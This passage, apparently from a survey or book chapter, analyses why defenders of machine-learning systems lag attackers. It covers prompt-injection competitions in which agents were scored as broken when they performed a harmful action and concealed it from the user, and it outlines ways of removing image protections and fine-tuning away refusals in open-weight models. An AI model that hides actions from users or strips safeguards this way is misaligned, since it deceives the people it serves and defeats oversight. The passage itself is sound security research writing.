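Public competitions have tested commercial models on a much larger scale. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, organised that competition and a later one on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the later competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In about four out of five scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed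 it in its reply to the user.

They report two measures that are easy to confuse. If participants made $m_x$ attempts on scenario $x$ and $s_x$ of them succeeded, then over $n$ scenarios

$$\text{rate per attempt} = \frac{\sum_x s_x}{\sum_x m_x} \qquad\qquad \text{share broken} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{s_x > 0\}$$

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%, and participants broke it in all 37. Reporting only that every model failed at least once would hide the difference between these two.

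The success rate per attempt depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and as a success. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The overall success rate is 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its success rate when success also requires concealing the action.

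An attacker's chance of success can vary widely between scenarios even when the average is low. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a scenario would survive all 320 with probability $0.995^{320}$, or about 20%, so we would expect about seven scenarios to survive, but 24 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may account for part of the gap, but the successes were probably concentrated in scenarios where the model was unusually weak. Someone deploying an agent would need to know whether their own use resembles one of those scenarios.

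*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post on Gray Swan's website, stresses that the number of successful attacks rose steadily with no sign of levelling off, and that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Both points are fair, but the steady rise does not mean that attacks kept succeeding in new scenarios, because the count removes only exact duplicates and a participant could add to it by rewording an attack that had already worked. Most of the inputs an agent reads also do not come from attackers.

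Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. However, a more skilled or persistent attacker with the same information could exceed these rates. The researchers ran most of the models with extended reasoning off, so the results may not apply to the same models with it on.

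Their follow-up experiment helps explain why old attacks make a poor test. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A list of attacks collected from weak models would therefore make a stronger one look immune, even though participants had broken it in a third of the scenarios. The experiment also showed some real progress, as 16% of all the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

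To keep the test from going out of date, Dziemian and his co-authors planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

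## Why the attacker has the advantage

In nearly every break described so far, a defender settled on a design and an attacker then searched for a way around it. Moving second is an advantage even between equally skilled opponents. Suppose a defender can run only one of two filters and an attacker can prepare only one of two attacks. Filter A stops only attack 1, and filter B stops only attack 2. The attack always succeeds if the attacker sees the defender's choice before choosing, and always fails if the defender sees the attacker's choice first.

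More generally, let $u(D,A)$ be the share of inputs that a defence $D$ handles correctly under an attack $A$. Then

$$\max_D \min_A u(D,A) \;\le\; \min_A \max_D u(D,A)$$

The left-hand side is the best result for a defender who commits first, and the right-hand side is the best result for one who sees the attack before choosing. Static evaluations measure something closer to the right-hand side, because researchers can adjust a defence until it stops a known set of attacks. The attacker's advantage disappears if a single defence does well against every attack, as a certified defence does within its stated budget.

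Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, described how his group's program altered malicious PDF files until a detector accepted them, running each one in a virtual environment to check that it was still harmful. Inserting one particular fragment was enough to get 162 of 500 files past the detector. The obvious defence was to lower the detector's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, but a new search then found files that scored below 0.25.

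### One success is enough

An attacker who can reuse an input needs to find only one that works. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attack that does not even alter the pictures. The attacker sends ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake, then sends that picture again and again. If the classifier's normal error rate is $r$, the search takes $1/r$ tries on average, so over $m$ tries the share of errors is about

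$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate would make its first mistake after about 50 pictures. Over 10,000 tries it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. To keep that figure down to 5%, its normal error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Adversarial training often increases mistakes on ordinary pictures, so it doesn't help.

Attackers who can choose among targets also save effort. Evans reported a white-box experiment in which fooling a CIFAR-10 network took an average of 82 steps per picture, but only 3.6 for the 20 easiest. A simple rule for choosing pictures came within 22% of the minimum number of steps needed for 20 successes, while choosing at random took about 20 times the minimum.

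The size of the attacker's advantage depends on their goal. Goodfellow gives the example of someone who wants a fake photograph to pass a detector. They can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts at no risk, and any damaging picture that passes will do. A burglar who has to fool a face recognition system with their own face has far less choice.

### Every possible input

Goodfellow and Papernot argue in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that defence is harder because a model has to give good answers on every possible input, but normally encounters only a tiny fraction of them. They compare most defences to a game of whack-a-mole, because each closes some holes and leaves others open.

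The number of possible inputs only partly explains the attacker's advantage. Programmers can prove that a sorting program works on infinitely many lists because "sorted" has an exact definition, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Goodfellow and Papernot also point out that researchers lack the mathematical tools to describe the solutions of the optimisation problems that attackers solve, which makes it hard to rule those solutions out. They thought it was still unknown whether defence is hopeless or defenders could one day have the advantage, as they do in cryptography.

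### Thin margins

Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, put numbers on the comparison with cryptography, crediting the idea to Evans:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Experts call it broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| System security | $2^{-32}$, or about 1 in 4 billion | $2^{-20}$, or about 1 in a million |
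| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$, or 1 in 2 | $2^{0}$, or always |

Machine learning researchers tolerate far more successful attacks than cryptographers do. A cryptographer would worry if an attacker's chance of success doubled, even if it stayed negligible. A machine learning researcher may publish a defence that fails on half the inputs under attack, and others call it broken only when it fails on nearly all of them.

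The rows measure slightly different things. The cipher figure is the chance of guessing a key, while the machine learning figure is roughly the share of inputs on which a full search succeeds. The practical difference is still enormous. Someone who tried a billion keys a second for a year would have about one chance in $10^{22}$ of finding a 128-bit key. An attacker facing a filter that fails independently on 0.5% of attempts would have an even chance of getting through within 139 attempts.

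Cryptographers can also widen their safety margin with little extra computation, since each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it. Nobody has found a comparable setting for a neural network. Carlini suggested that adversarial machine learning is where cryptography was before Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. If so, the margins are thin because of what researchers currently know, and they could improve.

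### Detecting an attack is no easier

A defender might hope to avoid the problem by detecting altered pictures and refusing to classify them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this gains less than it seems to. Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance $\varepsilon$. This means that it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$:

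1. Run the detector on the picture received, $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for a picture that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

If the attacker moved the original $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever picture $x'$ the search finds is close enough to the original for its label to be correct:

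$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

A detector with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8 implies a classifier with 90% at a budget of 4. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data, so such a detector would imply a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. One was reported to reach 75% on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier reached 30% at half the budget.

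The search in step 2 would take too much computing time for a neural network, so the theorem does not produce a practical classifier. A detector's claim could still be true if unlimited computing time made robust classification easy. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

A detector that fails the check is therefore suspect but not refuted, and one that passes may still be breakable. *The Odds are Odd*, the noise-based detector, was one of the two that passed, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it. The proof also requires a measure of distance from an original input. Most jailbreaks have no original input, so the theorem does not cover filters for language models.

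### Robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies the shortage of data in a model simple enough for exact proofs. Each input has $d$ values and belongs to one of two classes. In one class the values scatter around $\theta$, a list of numbers each typically about 1 in size, and in the other they scatter around $-\theta$. The scatter, $\sigma$, grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. A single value is therefore weak evidence of the class, but all of them together identify it reliably.

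One training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner uses the example's values as weights, reversing their signs if it belongs to the second class, and adds up the weighted values of each new input. The reason this fails under attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues gave for the panda:

1. The true signal contributes about $d$ to the total.
2. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight changes the total by about $\varepsilon d \sigma$, because the weights consist mostly of noise. The attack succeeds once $\varepsilon\sigma$ exceeds about 1.
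3. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. To resist the attack, the defender needs $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ below about 1, so $n$ must be at least about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. Any classifier trained on fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples will be wrong on nearly half the inputs under attack. The attacker in this proof needs only one fixed change per class, chosen without seeing the classifier, so hiding the model or changing it after the attack would not remove the defender's disadvantage.

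The result does not hold for all data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes small changes, so one example is enough again. This may be why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are much easier to defend than colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave almost perfect accuracy under attack on the training pictures but only 47% on new ones, which is consistent with a shortage of data.

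Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, found that unlabelled pictures, which are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones, can supply much of the extra data needed for robustness. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models extra data at first widens the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers.

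### Can a finite set of rules be enough?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every prompt. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the paper in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

He models the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the proof is valid. To begin with, he assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to the longest one would give a longer one. The rest of the argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

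1. Choose a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
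4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is a million, that is 20 bits. For large $n$ the program is far shorter than $n$ bits.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even where the statement is true.

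Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the theorem, because the unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, while a guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden. For example, a policy against every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet one line of code enforces it perfectly.

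Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt. The statement is then false for all of these prompts, which is the only reason the checker fails to prove it.

Vassilev's conclusion may still be right for policies about harm, which nobody can reduce to a list of words, but the evidence for it is the record of broken defences, not the theorem. Even a valid proof that a successful prompt exists would not give attackers the advantage, because they would still have to find it. Every encrypted message has a key that unlocks it, and the cipher is secure because finding the key takes too long. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt, and NIST concludes that, in practice, defenders should keep monitoring and updating until new exploits take more resources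 than attackers have.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit on how well a defender can check that programs are safe. In the paper, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. One program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved.

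The same trick works with any computation if the forbidden action is added at the end. A rulebook that could certify every safe program could therefore confirm every case in which a computation never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible. Violations are easier to confirm, since the gatekeeper can run the program and wait for the forbidden action.

This limits how useful a gatekeeper can be but does not guarantee that an attacker gets through. A gatekeeper can refuse every program it cannot certify, which stops all the unsafe ones but also turns away some safe ones. If programs have a time limit, every rule can be checked, though in the worst case this requires running the program for almost the whole limit. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from deliberately constructed cases and is not typical.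 His theorem is about programs, so it does not fix Vassilev's argument about prompts.

### Defences that change themselves

Because attackers gain by moving second, a defender might try to move last. Goodfellow proposed in 2019 that models should keep changing while in use. He argued that any fixed model, even one that randomises its answers, is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point. An attacker can look for an input that a randomised model usually gets wrong and keep sending it.

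Goodfellow's simplest example is a model that stores every input and gives no answer when one is repeated. This defeats an attacker who keeps resubmitting a single input that the model gets wrong, and it keeps the error rate at or below its normal level. It also blocks legitimate repeats, such as when two people check the same email for spam, and an attacker can get around it by adding a little noise to each repeat. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect thousands of different mistakes in private and use each one once. He presented the idea as an illustration and hoped that later models would change unpredictably enough to make an attacker's copy useless.

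Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that adjust either the picture or the network for each input. The results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, except for the defence marked with an asterisk, which had a budget of 2:

| What the defence does for each input | Running time | Claimed accuracy | Retested | Same model without it |
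|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the network's activity into a stable state | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's inner activity* | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Moves the picture away from all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the model's own answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cleans the picture until altered copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
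| Cleans the picture with a jointly trained network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Cleans the picture until a detector finds it harmless | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores the natural structure of the picture | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise with an image-generating model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

Four of the defences made an already robust model weaker, and one made no difference. The other four improved weak models, but the best of them reached only 33.7%, about half of what the strongest model in the table achieves with no added defence. These results also bear on the caveat in Tramèr's theorem, because they are some evidence that extra computing time when a model classifies a picture does not add much robustness, at least in the ways people have tried.

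Some of the inflated claims came from a default setting in AutoAttack that returns the original picture when the attack fails to fool a model. Several teams had attacked the model without their defence and then tested the defended version on the resulting pictures, many of which were therefore unaltered. In one case, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues replaced the unaltered pictures with the altered versions that had failed to fool the undefended model.

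None of these defences really moves last, because each responds to the input by a fixed procedure, and an attacker who knows the procedure can account for it when searching for an adversarial input. Goodfellow proposed a model that changes between queries in ways an attacker cannot predict. None of the nine defences attempts this, so their failure does not test his proposal.

### Keeping the defence secret

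Hiding a model's gradient from attackers is not enough to protect it, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that even if a model outputs only "airplane" and no probabilities, an attacker can train a substitute on its answers and use the substitute's gradient to craft adversarial examples.

Evans came to a similar conclusion about malware. His group's search used the detector's score to choose promising files, but a plain yes or no was enough, so hiding the score was not an effective defence. Croce and colleagues found the same with the defence that raises a model's confidence in its own answer. An attack that used only the final labels brought accuracy down to 66.6% with or without the defence, because raising the confidence had not changed which pictures the model got wrong.

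Secrecy still has some value, and the attack on MELON succeeded less often when the attacker did not know the design. Secrecy helps most where attackers get few attempts and failure has serious consequences for them. Goodfellow describes a guarded building where a face recognition system checks visitors against a list, and an intruder tries to fool it with specially patterned glasses. A guard may arrest anyone the system rejects, so the intruder can't try one pair after another, and even a modest error rate may put them off. If the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy, test glasses at home, and turn up only with a pair that works.

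## Defences that cannot be updated after release

People who post photographs, artists who post drawings and developers who publish a language model's weights can't update the defences in copies that others have already downloaded. By contrast, a vendor can still update a face recognition system after an intruder gets past it.

The attacker then keeps the advantage of moving second for good. Let $D_0$ be the defence as released and $\mathcal{A}_t$ the set of attacks that people know $t$ years later. If $u$ is again the share of cases in which the defence holds,

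$$\text{protection after } t \text{ years} = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}_t} u(D_0, A)$$

People discover new attacks and rarely forget old ones, so the protection that the original defence $D_0$ gives against the strongest known attack can fall but not rise. The operator of a hosted service can replace $D_0$ with something better. Nobody can patch the copies of a picture or model that have already been released, so their defence has to hold against every future attacker for as long as the picture or model is worth having.

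### Photographs that mislead face recognition

Large face recognition systems mostly compare pictures instead of learning a separate category for each person. A network called a feature extractor turns each face into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person should get similar lists. The operator collects pictures labelled with people's names, often from social media. To identify a new face, such as one from a security camera, the system finds the labelled picture whose list is closest to the new one.

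People use Fawkes and LowKey to alter their pictures before posting them, so that a facial recognition system stores the wrong features under their names. The tools don't alter the security camera picture that the system later tries to identify, whereas in the panda example the attacker changed the picture that the model had to classify.

Fawkes comes from a University of Chicago group that includes Shawn Shan, who also worked on the honeypot detector. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, pair a user's photograph $x$ with a photograph $x_T$ of someone whose features are very different. They then search for a small change $\delta$ that solves

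$$\min_\delta \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < \rho$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature extractor and $\rho$ limits how visible the change may be. The altered picture still looks like the user, but its features are close to the other person's. They reported at least 95% protection however the operator trained the model, and 100% against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

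LowKey has no second person to aim for. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, push the features as far as they can from those of the original, with a penalty for visible changes. They do this for four feature extractors at once, with and without blurring the picture, so that the change will also work on systems they cannot inspect. Their test used a collection of celebrity photographs and protected 100 of the people in it. The table gives the share of new pictures that each service identified correctly:

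| Service and measure | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 best | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

In tests by Cherepanova and colleagues, Fawkes did far worse than its designers had claimed. They report that the original test against commercial facial recognition services used a collection of only 50 pictures. In their own tests, Fawkes made almost no difference to whether the right person appeared among the 50 best matches, which matters because police often want a list of suspects.

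### Waiting for a better model

LowKey worked extremely well against the services of early 2021, but a picture posted that year has to fool later systems too. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr (2021) examined what someone who already holds the altered pictures can do. They used pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they altered every picture of that person available to the system. An ordinary system misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time.

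Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, so a facial recognition developer can train a model to recognise people despite the alterations these tools make. Researchers ran both tools on pictures of 265 people other than the protected users and trained the feature extractor to recognise each person from both the original and the altered versions. After this training, its error rate for protected users was no higher than for anyone else. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the alteration is fixed and can't respond to the new model. A separate detector, trained on 25 people, identified altered pictures of 20 others with 99.8% accuracy for LowKey and for Fawkes at full strength.

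A tool that used secret randomness for each user might prevent this kind of training, though Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that designing one is an open problem. It would not stop someone from waiting for a newer model that the tool cannot fool. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one of the models tested, the one it was built to fool. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, always fooled the model it targeted and often fooled several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, a model published in March 2021.

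LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the team had adapted to faces. CLIP is a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month that LowKey came out. Full training on faces raised CLIP's accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The team restored the resistance by averaging the weights of the original and adapted models, which left accuracy at 92% and the error rate under LowKey at 16%. An operator who had never heard of LowKey might well have kept the more accurate version. The experiment shows that a suitable model existed, but the team knew of no face recognition product built on CLIP.

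To see whether adversarial examples go out of date more generally, they altered ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers from 2015 or earlier and then tried them on later ones. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Published | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
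| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | October 2019 | 81% | 34% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The drop from 83% to 57% on later models is too small to call the old attack nearly ineffective, as the team does. Progress was also uneven, since the 2019 model did worse than the 2018 one. But whoever holds the pictures can choose any published model and needs only one that works.

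Emily Wenger, who helped design the photo-altering tool Fawkes, described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft's facial recognition service, the University of Chicago reported in 2021. Her colleague Ben Zhao expected "short term countermeasures" but told the university's computer science department that such tools would matter in the long run. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race, because a new version of the tool protects only new pictures. When a user altered half their pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the facial recognition model's error rate was 6%, although version 1.0 alone fooled the same model every time. A single unaltered picture was also enough to defeat the tools. Most people have unaltered pictures online from before the tools existed, and faces change slowly enough that a system that learned someone's face at 20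 can recognise them at 30.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Shan, Zhao and others in the same group later built tools for artists. To copy an artist's style, someone can train an image generator a little further (fine-tune it) on a handful of the artist's works. One of these tools, Glaze, makes small changes to an artwork so that the model processes it as a different style. Shan and colleagues give the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model might treat as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

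Nightshade goes further and is designed to damage the model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) explains that a model trained on the altered pictures learns to connect a prompt with an unrelated concept. People have downloaded the two tools over 8.8 million times in total, according to the project page for LightShed, a method for defeating them.

The Glaze team says on its website that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture will not remove the protection, but that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". The team keeps the code private to make adaptive attacks harder, but this has limited effect because an attacker can still run the program on any picture and compare the result with the original.

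An early removal method, IMPRESS, appeared in 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that it had little effect for artists who were not already famous enough for the model to know their style. In June 2024, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Five people compared each image with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals.

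The success rate is the share of judgements in favour of the image from protected art. At 50%, protection makes no difference, and near 0% it works very well. The rate was already 30% when no attempt was made to get around Glaze. The Glaze team's test implied a rate of at most 10%. Copying had succeeded in 6% of cases with protection and failed in 4% without it, and an image from protected art should win only in those two kinds of case. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to their fine-tuning script, which was standard but differed slightly from the one in the original test, and artists cannot control which script a forger uses.

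The best single method, noisy upscaling, takes two steps:

1. Add random noise to the protected picture, which drowns out the much weaker protective pattern.
2. Run the picture through an ordinary program for enlarging images, which has learned to remove such noise and takes the pattern out with it.

The Glaze team had tested a similar method, which compressed the picture before enlarging it, and found that Glaze withstood it. With noise instead of compression, the median success rate was above 40% against each of the three tools. The rate was similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection to IMPRESS does not apply to this method. A forger who tried four methods and kept the best image did better than one who worked from unprotected art and tried only once.

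The judges were online workers, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argue that the public's opinion matters too, since the public buys the art. Protection varied a lot between artists. It looked best for those whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures, and artists cannot check whether they are among them.

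### The makers' replies and LightShed

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling largely removed the protection added by version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 in response. They objected that the method destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art, so the forger loses some of the style along with the protection. After receiving the researchers' code, they acknowledged that it produced better images than their first reconstruction of the method had.

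Glaze's developers mainly argue that imperfect protection is still worth having. They compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers eventually get past them, and say that artists will re-glaze their pictures as the tool improves. But re-glazing a picture, unlike updating antivirus software, does nothing for copies that people have already downloaded. The developers are more convincing when they say that artists suffer harm now and that temporary protection can help. However, noisy upscaling uses only techniques that existed before Glaze was released, so Glaze was never secure against a forger who made an effort.

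An attacker can learn a lot from a protection tool that anyone can run. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such tools to make their own protected pictures, then trained a network to recognise what the tools add. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the network suppresses the picture's content, amplifies the protective pattern, and outputs an estimate $\hat\delta$ of that pattern. Subtracting this estimate from the protected picture $x$ gives the cleaned picture, $x - \hat\delta$.

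LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Many artists would be content if a company only discarded the pictures it detected, since their work would stay out of the training data. However, LightShed can also remove the protection, which leaves their work exposed. Foerster and colleagues report that the removal also works on Glaze and that one network can recognise several kinds of protection. In July 2026, the Glaze website still listed only two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling.

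*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can remove protections from pictures, and according to the University of Texas at San Antonio, a simple prompt is enough. Newer tools such as StyleGuard and AntiPure account for attempts at removal when they compute the protective changes they make to a picture. This may stop the removal models their designers know about, but forgers can still try later models on pictures that are already protected.

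### What still protects an old picture

The alteration to a photograph or drawing published years ago does little to stop anyone who makes an effort. It may still hinder a careless copier, as Glaze did when it held the copier's success rate to 30% instead of 50%. Reducing the number of copies also helps a little. Shan and colleagues advised Fawkes users to remove name tags from group photographs and to use privacy laws to have pictures taken down, though neither step affects a copy in a private collection.

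Rules about use can cover those copies, because a legislature can restrict what the holder does with a picture long after it is published. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people should look to legislation, not technology, for protection from face recognition. Artists have a weaker legal position because, according to legal analysts cited on the LightShed page, copyright protects particular works and not a style. Companies can also limit their own products, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it blocked some requests for images in the style of living artists. These measures can constrain a company or a police force, but not a forger who runs a model at home and ignores the law.

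### Models with public weights

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and replace the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that these controls do not work on people who have downloaded the weights. The only safeguards left are those in the weights, mainly the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A user can weaken these by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance, or by altering its internal activity as it runs. Some people then share the modified model, such as the "uncensored" version of a DeepSeek model listed in the references of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

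Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for withholding knowledge about weapons and keeping refusals in place, and claimed that it was the first to withstand its designers' red-teaming. The designers thanked Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and Nicholas Carlini, among others, for discussions. A few months later, these three and their colleagues argued in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that such safeguards are very hard to test and that an evaluation can easily make them look more durable than they are. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that the problem persists.

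As with Glaze, part of the difficulty is that the attacker chooses the training data, the settings and the number of steps, and a tester can try only some of the combinations. Attackers can also make unlimited attempts in private, since nobody can see or stop what they do with their own copy.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. This is a more promising basis for a lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse, because fine-tuning can restore an ability that refusals only hide. To teach a model what it never learned, an attacker must find the missing material and pay for the extra training. Filtering does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can do both.

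If a safeguard fails, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using and sharing it. The main decision therefore comes before release, when the developer can still test the model privately with its safeguards removed and withhold the weights if its capabilities are alarming. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading developers of open models were running such tests rigorously. Meta, for instance, generally published no figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

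## Keeping a deployed defence current

A company that runs its own spam filter or language model can replace its defence whenever someone gets past it. Staying current means repeating the same round of work for as long as the service runs:

1. Watch the traffic for signs that something is getting through.
2. Find the new attacks, either in the traffic, through reports from outsiders or by attacking the system oneself.
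3. Label them, so that there are examples of what to block and what to allow.
4. Retrain the model or change the rules.
5. Test the new version for lost performance on ordinary inputs and for old attacks that work again.
6. Release it and return to step 1.

The speed of this cycle matters as much as the strength of each repair. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new attack appears 30 days after each repair and the next repair takes 10 days. Each cycle then lasts 40 days, and the system is exposed for 10 of them, or 25% of the time. If a repair takes 2 days, the system is exposed for 2 days in 32, or about 6%. In general, if a defence holds for $a$ days and a repair takes $r$ days,

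$$\text{share of time exposed} = \frac{r}{a+r}$$

If repairs take 10 days, the defence would have to hold for 150 days instead of 30 to reduce exposure to 6%. Defenders who have little hope of making a defence last five times longer may find it easier to speed up repairs. Repair time is counted from when the attack first works, so it includes any weeks before someone notices.

### What two decades of spam and malware show

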